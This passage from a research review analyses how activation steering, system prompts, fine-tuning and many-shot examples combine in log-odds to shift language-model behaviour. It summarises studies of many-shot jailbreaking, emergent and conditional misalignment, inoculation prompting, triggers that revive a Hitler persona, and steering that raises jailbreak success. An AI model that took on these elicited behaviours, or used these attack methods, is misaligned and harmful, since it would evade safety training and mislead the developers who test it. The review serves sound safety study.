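The evidence also covers a narrow range of models, tasks and methods. The largest model Bigelow and colleagues tested is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Nearly all of their tasks offered a choice between a persona and its opposite, and they used only one method to make steering vectors. Steering had no clear effect in another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these concepts in a non-linear way, or that the method failed to find a good vector. Steering also usually worked well at only one layer or a few.

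### Steering on top of instructions

A system prompt usually tells a model how to behave instead of showing it examples. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) combined system prompts with activation steering in Llama 2 13B Chat. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but the paper includes results for every combination of prompt and steering tested, so readers can calculate the interaction.

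They made each steering vector from pairs of identical multiple-choice questions, one ending with the answer that showed a behaviour and the other with the opposite answer. The vector was the average difference in activations between the two. They also wrote one-sentence system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, then measured the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour on 50 new questions. In the table, "predicted" is the result of adding, in log-odds, the separate effects of the prompt and the steering.

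| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Steering only | Both, predicted | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination with other AIs** | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| **Corrigibility** | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| **Hallucination** | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| **Myopic reward** | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| **Survival instinct** | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
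| **Sycophancy** | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| **Refusal** | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Corrigibility is willingness to accept correction or modification, and myopic reward is a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The label "survival instinct" is misleading, because a high score means the model is comfortable with being switched off.

The predictions are wrong by about 3 percentage points on average. Adding plain probabilities instead gives an average error of about 6 points and predicts impossible values above 1 for corrigibility and refusal. Hallucination is the clearest case of amplification, since the prompt had no useful effect alone but the combination beat steering alone by 9 points. For refusal, the combination scored 3 points lower than the prompt alone, but with 50 questions that may be noise. All of these figures are probabilities averaged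 over questions, so an accurate prediction doesn't prove that the effects add on each question.

Adding the two effects predicts behaviour less well when the prompt and steering oppose each other. The same grid has 14 such combinations. Seven pair an encouraging prompt with steering against the behaviour, and seven do the reverse. For these, the log-odds predictions are off by almost 9 points on average. In one case, steering against short-sightedness almost cancelled the effect of a prompt that encouraged it. The predicted probability of a short-sighted answer was 0.78, but the observed probability was 0.48.

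Corrigibility shows the opposite pattern. A prompt telling the model never to let a user change it lowered the probability of a corrigible answer only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. Steering towards corrigibility raised the probability to 0.83 without the prompt but only to 0.59 with it, well below the predicted 0.81. An instruction that has little effect on its own can therefore block much of the effect of another pressure.

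Later studies mostly find that steering and prompting together have a larger effect than either alone, but few can test whether the effects add up. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 14 models towards and away from five personality traits, such as extraversion. Combining steering with a personality prompt beat either method alone in 13 of them. Scores run up to 10, and a model that neither method moved would score 6. Gemma 3 27B scored 7.5 with steering, 9.0 with the prompt and 9.5 with both. Adding the two gains would give 10.5, which is above the maximum. Most of the other models have the same problem, so we can't tell from these scores whether the methods interfere with each other or the maximum hides part of their combined effect.

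Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a case where steering appeared to add nothing to the effect of a prompt. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them extraverted and half introverted. Steering alone shifted the model's choices between extraverted and introverted statements. When the system prompt also described an extraverted character, the model's choices matched the description at every steering strength they tried, in both directions. They suggest that instructions in ordinary language take priority over changes to activations.

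A simpler possibility is that the description in the prompt outweighed the steering without cancelling it. The experiment recorded the model's choices but not their probabilities, so the steering's effect could have gone undetected. If the description added 10 to the log-odds of an extraverted choice and the steering subtracted 3, the model would still choose the extraverted statement more than 99.9% of the time, even though the steering had its full effect. Measuring the probability of each statement would show whether the description cancelled the steering or only outweighed it.

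Steering and prompting also combine differently from one model to another, so an interaction measured on one model is a poor guide to how they will combine in the next. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), using both methods brought three models closer to the values that people in particular countries report in surveys than either method did alone. The prompt mostly pushed Gemma further in the direction that steering had already taken it. In Qwen, the prompt changed both the direction and the distance. In Llama, it changed the direction, but the model moved very little.

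Some of this variation may come from how prompts change a model's activations. Steering with a fixed vector shifts the activations in the same direction and by the same amount at every token, but *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that the size of the change a prompt makes differs considerably between tokens. A prompt and a steering vector for the same trait may therefore act most strongly on different parts of a reply, and their joint effect would depend on which parts matter for the behaviour.

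Steering can also interfere with how a model processes a prompt. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt describing a mistake they had made in an earlier session, then had a user ask about it. Qwen3.6-27B scored 94 out of 100 for honesty, as rated by another model, when the prompt told it to be truthful, and 31 when the prompt told it to deflect. Adding a fixed honesty vector to the activations for both the prompt and the reply raised the lower score to 80, while adding it only to those for the reply raised it to 45. Two other steering methods showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Herbster and colleagues think that steering the activations for the prompt weakens the instruction to deflect before the reply begins. If so, part of the gain comes from reducing the instruction's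 effect, and the effects of steering and the prompt can't be independent.

### Steering after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and steering are more alike than they seem. A typical layer in a language model multiplies its input, h, by a grid of weights, W, and adds a fixed vector, c. Fine-tuning usually changes W, while steering has the same effect as changing c. Xu and colleagues write both changes in one expression:

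output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (c + m₂Δc)

Fine-tuning shifts the layer's output by m₁ΔW·h, which depends on the input, while steering shifts it by a fixed amount, m₂Δc. The two shifts add exactly within this layer, but later layers can change their combined effect, and fine-tuning that changes earlier layers will also alter h. Xu and colleagues found that weight changes and steering vectors produced curves of much the same shape, with a straight section followed by a bend and a plateau.

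Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B Chat towards and against each behaviour, using the same questions they had used to make the steering vectors. They then steered each copy towards the behaviour. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly the answers to 50 open-ended questions showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after steering.

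| Behaviour | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned towards it | Fine-tuned against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | 3.28 → 3.84 | 5.12 → 5.80 | 3.96 → 4.22 |
| **Myopic reward** | 1.65 → 4.38 | 3.50 → 6.16 | 0.92 → 6.00 |
| **Corrigibility** | 2.82 → 4.70 | 6.49 → 7.28 | 1.60 → 2.92 |
| **Survival instinct** | 4.75 → 5.66 | 8.86 → 8.80 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| **Refusal** | 4.62 → 4.62 | 5.34 → 4.42 | 4.34 → 4.34 |

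For hallucination and myopic reward, the effects of steering and training towards the behaviour nearly add in rating points. Steering raised the hallucination score by 0.56 in the original model and 0.68 in the fine-tuned one, and the myopic reward score by 2.73 and 2.66. The effect on corrigibility partly saturates: steering added 1.88 points without training and 0.79 after it. The effect on survival instinct saturates completely, and the copy trained in the opposite direction scored zero regardless of steering. Fine-tuning raised the refusal score from 4.62 to 5.34, but steering the fine-tuned model towards refusal lowered it to 4.42, below its level before fine-tuning.

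The most worrying result is for myopic reward. Training against the behaviour lowered the unsteered model's score from 1.65 to 0.92. But steering raised the trained model's score to 6.00, compared with 4.38 for the original model under the same steering. This is another reversal, since training that reduced short-sighted answers in the unsteered model increased them under steering. A developer who tested only the unsteered model would have concluded that the training had made it safer.

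One result on 50 questions is weak evidence, especially because GPT-4's ratings can depend on how the rating instructions are worded. Panickssery and colleagues also tested the same fine-tuned model on multiple-choice questions, where they measured probabilities directly. There, steering raised the average probability of a myopic answer only from 0.00 to 0.01. These rounded figures don't show how large the change was in log-odds, but for practical purposes, the training resisted steering on the multiple-choice questions and not on the ones GPT-4 rated.

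The multiple-choice results for training towards a behaviour also show saturation on the log-odds scale. For coordination with other AIs, the average probability was 0.30 in the original model, 0.75 with steering and 0.80 with fine-tuning. Adding these effects in log-odds predicts 0.97 for the two combined, but the observed probability was 0.84. Steering and fine-tuning were based on the same set of questions, so their effects may have largely overlapped.

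*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) argues that steering and fine-tuning can each make changes that the other can't, and reports that training both at once raised performance above the best that either achieved alone. The two were trained to complement each other, though, unlike the pressures that different people apply to a deployed model.

Steering can also come before training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built a steering effect permanently into the weights of five models, then trained the models further on ordinary material. One of these edits reduced a model's tendency to refuse requests. Further training on example responses removed 69% of this edit's effect on average, while training with rewards based on human preferences removed only 2%. The two types of training also used different material, which may explain part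 of the gap.

In both cases the later training left the edit in place, reversing on average only 0.4% of what it had changed in the weights. The training offset the earlier change in behaviour in some other way, so both pressures remained in the model. A third pressure that weakened the later training could in principle bring the earlier effect back, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Honesty steering in a misaligned model

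In a more recent test, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material. This produced emergent misalignment, meaning that the narrow training led to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. They then steered the model with an honesty vector taken from it before the fine-tuning.

The study used two steering methods that change a token's activations only if they are not already on the honest side of a threshold. The first moves these activations to a fixed target on the honest side. The second mirrors them across the threshold, so those that start furthest from it move the most. Honesty here means the score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when pressured to lie.

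| | Original model | Misaligned model | Steered to a target | Steered by mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned answers** | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| **Average alignment score (out of 100)** | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| **Honesty on MASK** | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

For honesty alone, the effects come close to adding. In a separate run, the two methods raised the original model's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5% respectively. Adding the same increases in log-odds to the misaligned model's 46.2% predicts 76% and 70%, and the observed scores were a few points higher, at 79.4% and 74.6%. The original model's starting score differed between the two runs, so a gap of this size is only weak evidence against adding. The first method may also overwrite the effect of fine-tuning instead of adding to it, because it moves activations to the same target wherever fine-tuning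 left them.

Steering raised honesty well above its original level, but misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%. If fine-tuning and steering had pushed the model in opposite directions along a single line, steering this strong should also have brought misaligned answers back to zero. Fine-tuning must have changed something that the honesty vector doesn't affect, so the two pressures did not cancel along one line. Damage from the steering itself is an unlikely explanation for the remaining misaligned answers. Moving activations to a target lowered the original model's score on a test of general knowledge by about 16 points, but mirroring lowered it by only about 3 and left fewer misaligned answers.

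## Does training change how a model responds to context?

In the simplest case, training would set a model's starting point, and context would move the model by the same amount from any starting point. Training would then change only b in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, where b is the log-odds of a behaviour with no steering and no examples. Suppose the travel insurer's system prompt adds 3 to the log-odds of a false promise in the original model. If training and context add, the prompt also adds 3 after fine-tuning, and separate tests of the prompt and the fine-tuning are enough to predict how often the fine-tuned assistant will make false promises. That prediction will be wrong if training changes the prompt's effect.

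### The many-shot power law

Worked examples of bad behaviour are a convenient way to test this, because an experimenter can count them. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that puts a long invented conversation before the real request. In the conversation, an assistant complies with one harmful request after another. On several tasks, five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. A power law described the trend on every task they tested:

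−log P = Cn^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful reply and n is the number of examples. C largely determines how unlikely the reply is after a single example, and α determines how quickly further examples make it more likely. K is the level that −log P approaches as n increases. If K is zero, enough examples will bring the probability as close to 100% as an attacker wants.

Anil and colleagues then measured how these numbers changed during training. Ordinary safety training raised C but did not lower α, whether the models learned from sample answers or from rewards. They also trained models to give harmless replies to this particular attack, using prompts with up to ten examples. C rose again, α hardly changed, and K did not change significantly. An attacker would need more examples after any of this training, but adding examples would still have an effect.

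Changing the format of the invented conversation also affected C but not α. Larger models had a larger α, so they picked up the bad behaviour from fewer examples. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks and suspect that lowering α for bad behaviour could also make a model worse at learning useful tasks from examples.

The slope did change in one case. When the examples in the prompt showed harmless replies, supervised training reduced their effect to zero. This is a case of saturation, since training had already taught the model to give such replies and the examples had little to add.

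These curves are limited evidence about misbehaviour because P is the probability of one particular harmful reply. That reply may be several sentences long, and a model can comply with a request in many different words. P is close to an ordinary rate of behaviour for yes-or-no questions about personality, but not for long replies.

### Why a larger C is not a shift in log-odds

An unchanged α sounds like additivity, and on one scale it is. If K is zero, taking logarithms a second time gives:

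ln(−ln P) = ln C − α ln n

Training changes the first term and the examples change the second, and the two do not interact. On the log-odds scale, however, they do. When P is small, ln P is almost equal to the log-odds, so going from one example to four raises the log-odds by about C(1 − 4^(−α)). Doubling C doubles that gain, whereas shifting the prior would leave it unchanged.

The table compares two hypothetical kinds of training that have the same effect on a prompt with one example. Before training, C is 6, α is 0.5 and K is zero. One kind of training doubles C, and the other subtracts 6 from the log-odds however many examples the prompt contains.

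| Examples in the prompt | Before training | C doubles | Log-odds fall by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| **4** | 5.0% | 0.25% | 0.013% |
| **16** | 22% | 5.0% | 0.07% |
| **64** | 47% | 22% | 0.22% |

If C doubles, the benefit of training shrinks from 6 units of log-odds with one example to about 1 unit with 64. A developer who measured the benefit on short prompts and assumed that log-odds add would expect a rate of 0.2% with 64 examples, but the actual rate would be 22%, about 100 times higher.

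Doubling C also raises the number of examples needed to reach a 10% rate from about 7 to 27. In general, doubling C multiplies the elicitation distance by 2^(1/α), which is 4 here and would be 16 if α were 0.25. But a shift can have the same effect. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, with the values used earlier, lowering b from −6 to −12 moves the crossover point from 36 examples to 144, also a factor of 4. So a tester can't tell from a longer elicitation distance which kind of change the training made, and would have to measure the model's response at several numbers of examples, before and after training.

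### Does safety training only change the prior?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a rival law from Bayes' theorem. As in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, each example is evidence, here about which task the prompt calls for. With two candidate tasks, one harmful and one harmless, the log-odds of the harmful task after n examples are:

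ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) + kn ln(p₁/p₂)

The two tasks have prior probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, and they assign probabilities p₁ and p₂ to an example of the harmful behaviour. The number k measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The probability of another harmful reply is the average of p₁ and p₂, weighted by how likely each task is after the examples in the context. Training that changes only the priors shifts the log-odds between the tasks by the same amount however many examples the context contains, so the effects of training and context add up on that scale.

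Under this law every example counts equally, so after a shift in the prior the attacker needs a fixed number of extra examples. If training subtracts 6 from the prior and each example adds 0.5, the attacker needs 12 more examples, whether the attack previously took 10 or 100. Under the power law with α = 0.5 and K = 0, doubling C would quadruple the number of examples needed, from 10 to 40 or from 100 to 400.

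Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviours, but with enough examples the estimated probability of the harmful task still rose to its maximum. They concluded that tuning had changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of the harmful task.

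Their results with toy models were more mixed. They trained small models on artificial sequences from five sources, then trained them further to favour one source. Small amounts of supervised training mostly changed the priors, and larger models needed more of it to suppress the unwanted sources. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed more than the priors. It even lowered the probabilities for the source it was meant to favour, and every law fitted less well as this training continued.

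The quality of the fit also doesn't settle whether a shift or a larger C is the better description. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no theoretical basis. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. But when Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve from the toy models and tested it on the rest, the Bayesian law predicted best. They don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

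### Training that changes the slope

Later work found that training can change the slope after all. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. The table gives the percentage of replies that one AI judge rated inappropriate when the examples in the prompt showed an assistant insulting its user.

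| | No examples | 4 examples | 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the extra training** | 2% | 42% | 96% |
| **After the extra training** | 2% | 2% | 0% |

With no examples, the training made no visible difference, but with 48 it made a difference of 96 percentage points, which is almost the reverse of what a change in starting point would produce. On three sets of harmful requests, the longest prompts produced inappropriate replies between 21% and 46% of the time before training and between 1% and 4% afterwards. Two of those sets came from sources the training had not used.

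Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their result to the variety of formats in their training data. Half of their attack examples replaced the standard labels that mark who is speaking with invented ones. It may also have helped that their attacks contained up to 65 examples, compared with at most ten in the earlier training by Anil and colleagues. The model still learned a harmless number task from examples just as well, so training can reduce the effect of bad examples without a general loss of in-context learning, at least in a small model.

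This result covers only prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful requests, the bad reply was still becoming more likely as examples were added to the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that failures would begin at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B accepts prompts of that length, so for those requests the training may only have increased the number of examples the attack needs.

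### Personas before and after training

Researchers often ask a model to answer as a particular sort of person, such as a retiree or someone comfortable with risk. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this harmless kind of context for a more direct test on the log-odds scale. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, they changed one attribute of the description at a time and measured how far the log-odds between two possible answers moved. They tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair being a base model and a version with further training.

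Training changed how strongly attributes affected the models, as well as moving their starting point. The average size of the effects after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the original, depending on which pair of versions was compared. The change also varied within a model. In OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, the first stage of training amplified the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks.

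Much of the change in how a model responds to context could be uniform scaling. Training that makes a model more decisive multiplies all of its log-odds, so every attribute's effect grows by the same factor. Zhou and colleagues found that one multiplier for each pair accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared size of the effects after training. Using separate multipliers for each attribute and task improved predictions on new questions by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5, with less certain gains elsewhere. In the three models where they could separate the stages of training, uniform scaling described the effects of direct preference optimisation much better than those of the earlier supervised training.

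A multiplier above 1, like a larger C, means that training strengthens the effect of context in log-odds. But Zhou and colleagues found no general rule for how much. They took the pattern of multipliers from one pair of models and applied it to another, adjusting only its overall size. In 40 of 42 cases, this predicted worse than a single multiplier. The study covers forced choices about opinions, decisions and social judgments, so it offers no direct evidence about misbehaviour.

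### Misbehaviour that depends on cues from training

The clearest evidence on misbehaviour comes from fine-tuning on bad data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three methods for preventing emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three could make a model look safe on ordinary questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the prompt resembled the training data, and it extended to subjects unrelated to that data.

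In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, on a mixture of insecure computer code and helpful conversations. They then asked eight open-ended questions, either plainly or with a system prompt that required the answer in a coding format. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, coding format |
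|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| **90%** | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The coding format elicited some misaligned answers even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data. Raising that share from 20% to 90% added only 0.15 to GPT-4o's log-odds of a misaligned answer in the coding format, and 0.5 to GPT-4.1's. On some questions, misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code grew, and repeated training runs showed that this wasn't noise.

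Training on data other than code can also make misalignment depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were dangerous only when the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were dangerous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three questions with a maritime theme 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. It never gave misaligned answers to the same questions without the theme.

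The low rates make it hard to prove in log-odds that fine-tuning amplified the effect of the coding format, although these figures look like strong amplification. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even in the coding format, but a test of this size could easily miss an increase from 0.001% to 0.1% caused by the format. Such an increase would be a shift of 4.6 in log-odds, and the same shift would take a fine-tuned model from 0.4% to 29%. The effects of fine-tuning and format could therefore add in log-odds.

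Comparing the mixture with GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone avoids the zero rates. Dubiński and colleagues cite rates of 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% with coding cues for that model, a rise of 2.0 in log-odds. With the 90% mixture, the rate rose from below 0.4% to 25%, which is at least 4.4 in log-odds. On that scale, mixing in a small amount of good data seems to have more than doubled the effect of the coding context. The comparison is rough because the first pair of rates comes from an earlier experiment.

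Later training on good data, by contrast, may have lowered GPT-4o's rates of misaligned answers in the coding format and on plain questions by roughly the same amount in log-odds. After 10,000 helpful examples, the rate in the coding format fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate on plain questions. That is a gap of 2.3 in log-odds, close to the gap of 2.0 before this training. But 0.41% represents only about ten answers out of 2,400. In an Anthropic experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, the effect of later training did depend on context. Safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of the model as an agent.

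#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately creates an interaction between training and context. The developer takes training examples of bad behaviour and adds a system prompt that requests or excuses that behaviour, then leaves the prompt out when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will link the behaviour to the prompt and behave well without it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs.

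Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on data that leads GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. Models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. Seven of the ten models trained with inoculation did so at most 1% of the time, but restoring the inoculation prompt brought the rate close to 100%. On general questions, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the prompt and 13% with it, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation.

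The persona also returned with a system prompt that meant the opposite of the original, and with some that shared only a few words with it. For one such prompt, the rate at which the persona appeared ranged from 0% to 90% between models that differed only in their random training seed. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the system prompt was very close to the original. Given this variation, a developer would struggle to guess which contexts to test.

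The interaction was weaker when the training data was closer to what the model would have written itself. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's replies, and 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning, 6.3% after it was removed, and 18.4% with data from a model that had not reasoned. Anthropic's training used both the model's own outputs and reasoning, which may partly explain its better results.

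*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that directly targets the interaction between training and context. It trains an inoculated model to respond to the restored inoculation prompt the same way it would respond without that prompt.

The number of models at risk is uncertain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had mastered its task. However, Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment after training on mixed data in DeepSeek-V3.1 as well as in the OpenAI models.

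### Good training data and the wrong context

Conditional misalignment starts with bad data, which a careful developer might filter out. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, showed that good data can cause a similar problem. They fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 examples of behaviour that was appropriate in one setting, then asked them questions from another where it would be wrong. For example, it is normal for a farmer to choose animals by sex, but wrong for an employer to choose job applicants that way.

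| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection by sex in farming** | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| **Sharing and keeping research data** | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| **Factual accounts of dangerous acts** | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The ranges cover the four models. General tests barely registered the change. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model went above 2%.

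The effect of training Qwen3-4B on the farming examples depended on the topic of the question. Training added about 4.5 to the log-odds of a misaligned answer for questions about gender equality and 1.4 for questions about privacy, but made almost no difference for questions about physical safety. A single figure for the effect would therefore be wrong for nearly every topic.

Bakman and colleagues trace the problem to how models represent questions internally. A question about choosing livestock and one about choosing staff have a similar structure, and they produced similar activations before the training. Fine-tuning then shifted both in similar directions, as one would expect if the shift depends on the input. When the researchers reduced the resemblance during training, misalignment fell in most cases. Rewording the privacy questions also lowered the rates but left them well above their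 original level, so shared vocabulary can't be the whole cause.

Adding a few appropriate answers from the test setting to the prompt removed nearly all of the misalignment, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality. Telling the models to consider the context was much less reliable. It lowered misalignment rates on privacy by up to 6 percentage points but sometimes made the models worse in the other two settings. In training, adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help with privacy, but adding 50 privacy examples brought the rates back to normal. Both remedies that worked require knowing which setting the behaviour will spread to.

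### Length and content

Most of these experiments changed the length and content of the context together. A prompt with 256 bad examples is much longer than one with five, so part of its effect could come from length alone. OpenAI's observation that safeguards weaken in long conversations is ambiguous in the same way, because longer conversations also contain more requests, repetition and earlier replies.

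Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive material after prompts filled with examples from other harmful categories. The attack failed when all the examples came from a single category, discrimination. With examples from a wide range of categories, it worked about as well as it did with examples of deception. The number of examples was similar in each case, so their content made the difference.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length without demonstrations of bad behaviour. They placed each of 100 openly harmful requests inside a long text and ended with a neutral question about the contents. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. By comparison, the 48 insulting exchanges that made Llama-3.1-8B respond with insults almost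 every time took up about 8,000 tokens. The models and behaviours differ, but the gap is so large that length alone is unlikely to explain the many-shot results.

The models differed widely. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded safely to every open request at all three lengths. Gemini-3-flash's rate of safe responses fell from 100% to 72% and then to 55%. Without Gemini-3-flash, the average at 64,000 tokens would be 97%.

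Fu and colleagues also split the harmful request into pieces that the model had to put together. With no added text, the average share of safe responses was already down to between 52% and 60%, depending on how they split the request. With 64,000 tokens, it fell to between 40% and 45%. This drop of 12 to 15 percentage points is larger than the 5-point drop for open requests, but in log-odds it is smaller, about 0.5 or 0.6 compared with at least 3. Length and hidden intent therefore amplify each other in percentage points but interfere with each other in log-odds. Neither conclusion is reliable, because the averages pool 15 very different models.

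Gemini-2.5-flash shows an interaction on any measurement scale, because added text had opposite effects on two kinds of request. With 64,000 tokens of added text, its rate of safe responses fell from 100% to 91% for open requests but rose from 9% to 36% for requests split in the most complicated way. The longer text may have made it harder for this model to work out what the pieces meant. But the models could generally reassemble harmless requests accurately, so Fu and colleagues don't think retrieval failures explain their overall results.

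Extra text may also weaken the effect of a pressure. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of base models, a statement about one trait had only 2% to 10% as much effect inside a full personal profile as it had alone. They couldn't tell whether the cause was the profile's length, the statement's position or the other details about the person.

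## Do combined attacks succeed more often than single ones?

In most published experiments, two attacks together succeed more often than either one alone. That result doesn't show how the pressures combine, because it would occur if their effects simply added, and also in many cases where they partly interfered. Some of the pressures in these experiments were not meant as attacks. For example, a developer may steer a model to refuse fewer harmless requests and find that it still refuses openly harmful ones but complies more often with jailbreak prompts.

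### Steering against needless refusals

Safety training can make a model too cautious, so that it refuses, for example, to tell a user how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods for reducing such refusals in four small open models. Each method was set up to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

They then tested the models on plainly harmful requests and on 2,500 jailbreak prompts (25 jailbreaks combined with 100 harmful requests). A classifier scored the replies for harmfulness. The table shows the average scores, as percentages, for the simplest method. Its vector is the average difference in activations between wanted and unwanted replies. The last two columns show the interaction, first in percentage points and then in log-odds, treating the scores as rates.

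| Model | Neither | Steering only | Jailbreak only | Both | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 3% | 7% | 45% | 73% | +24 | +0.3 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | 12% | 14% | 40% | 56% | +14 | +0.5 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 5% | 13% | 8% | 23% | +7 | +0.2 |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | 8% | 4% | 40% | 56% | +20 | +1.4 |

The amplification is large in percentage points but mostly modest in log-odds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the observed joint score was 73%, while adding percentages predicts 49% and adding log-odds predicts 67%. The interaction in log-odds was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and method, and ranged from −0.3 to +1.4 across all 20, with a median of about 0.5. But those 20 results share only four baselines, and a baseline of 3% is sensitive to chance and even to rounding.

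All five steering methods lowered Gemma's harmfulness score on plain requests from 8% to 4%, but raised it on jailbreak prompts from 40% to between 50% and 56%. If both changes are real, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can make the effects of steering and jailbreaking add up. The fall on plain requests may be due to chance, since most of the changes Goyal and Daumé found on such requests were not statistically significant. Even so, a developer who tested only plain requests would have had no reason to suspect that steering had made Gemma less safe.

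Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest amplification in percentage points, mainly because the jailbreaks barely worked on it to begin with. In log-odds, steering changed its response to jailbreaks by roughly 1.2, about the same as in Llama-3.1-8B.

The contrast between plain requests and jailbreaks is partly a product of the design. Goyal and Daumé chose the strength and position of the steering to maximise the gap between the model's compliance with requests that only sound harmful and its compliance with genuinely harmful ones. This means they tuned the steering for plain harmful requests, but not for jailbreaks. A careful developer would probably tune it similarly, so the result still matters in practice.

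### Steering towards compliance or a format

Steering can make models less safe even when requests are not combined with an attack. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three open models either to comply more readily or to write in JSON, a structured format that software can read. They built both kinds of steering vector from harmless material. They measured how often the models gave harmful answers to 400 harmful requests, with and without an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites each request based on the model's replies.

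The table shows the cases for which they give all four rates. For the second row, they built the compliance vector from the same material plus harmful requests paired with refusals.

| Model and steering | Neither | Steering only | Attack only | Both | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B, compliance** | 4% | 36% | 73% | 93% | −12 | −1.0 |
| **Llama-3-8B, compliance with refusals** | 4% | 5% | 73% | 76% | +2 | −0.1 |
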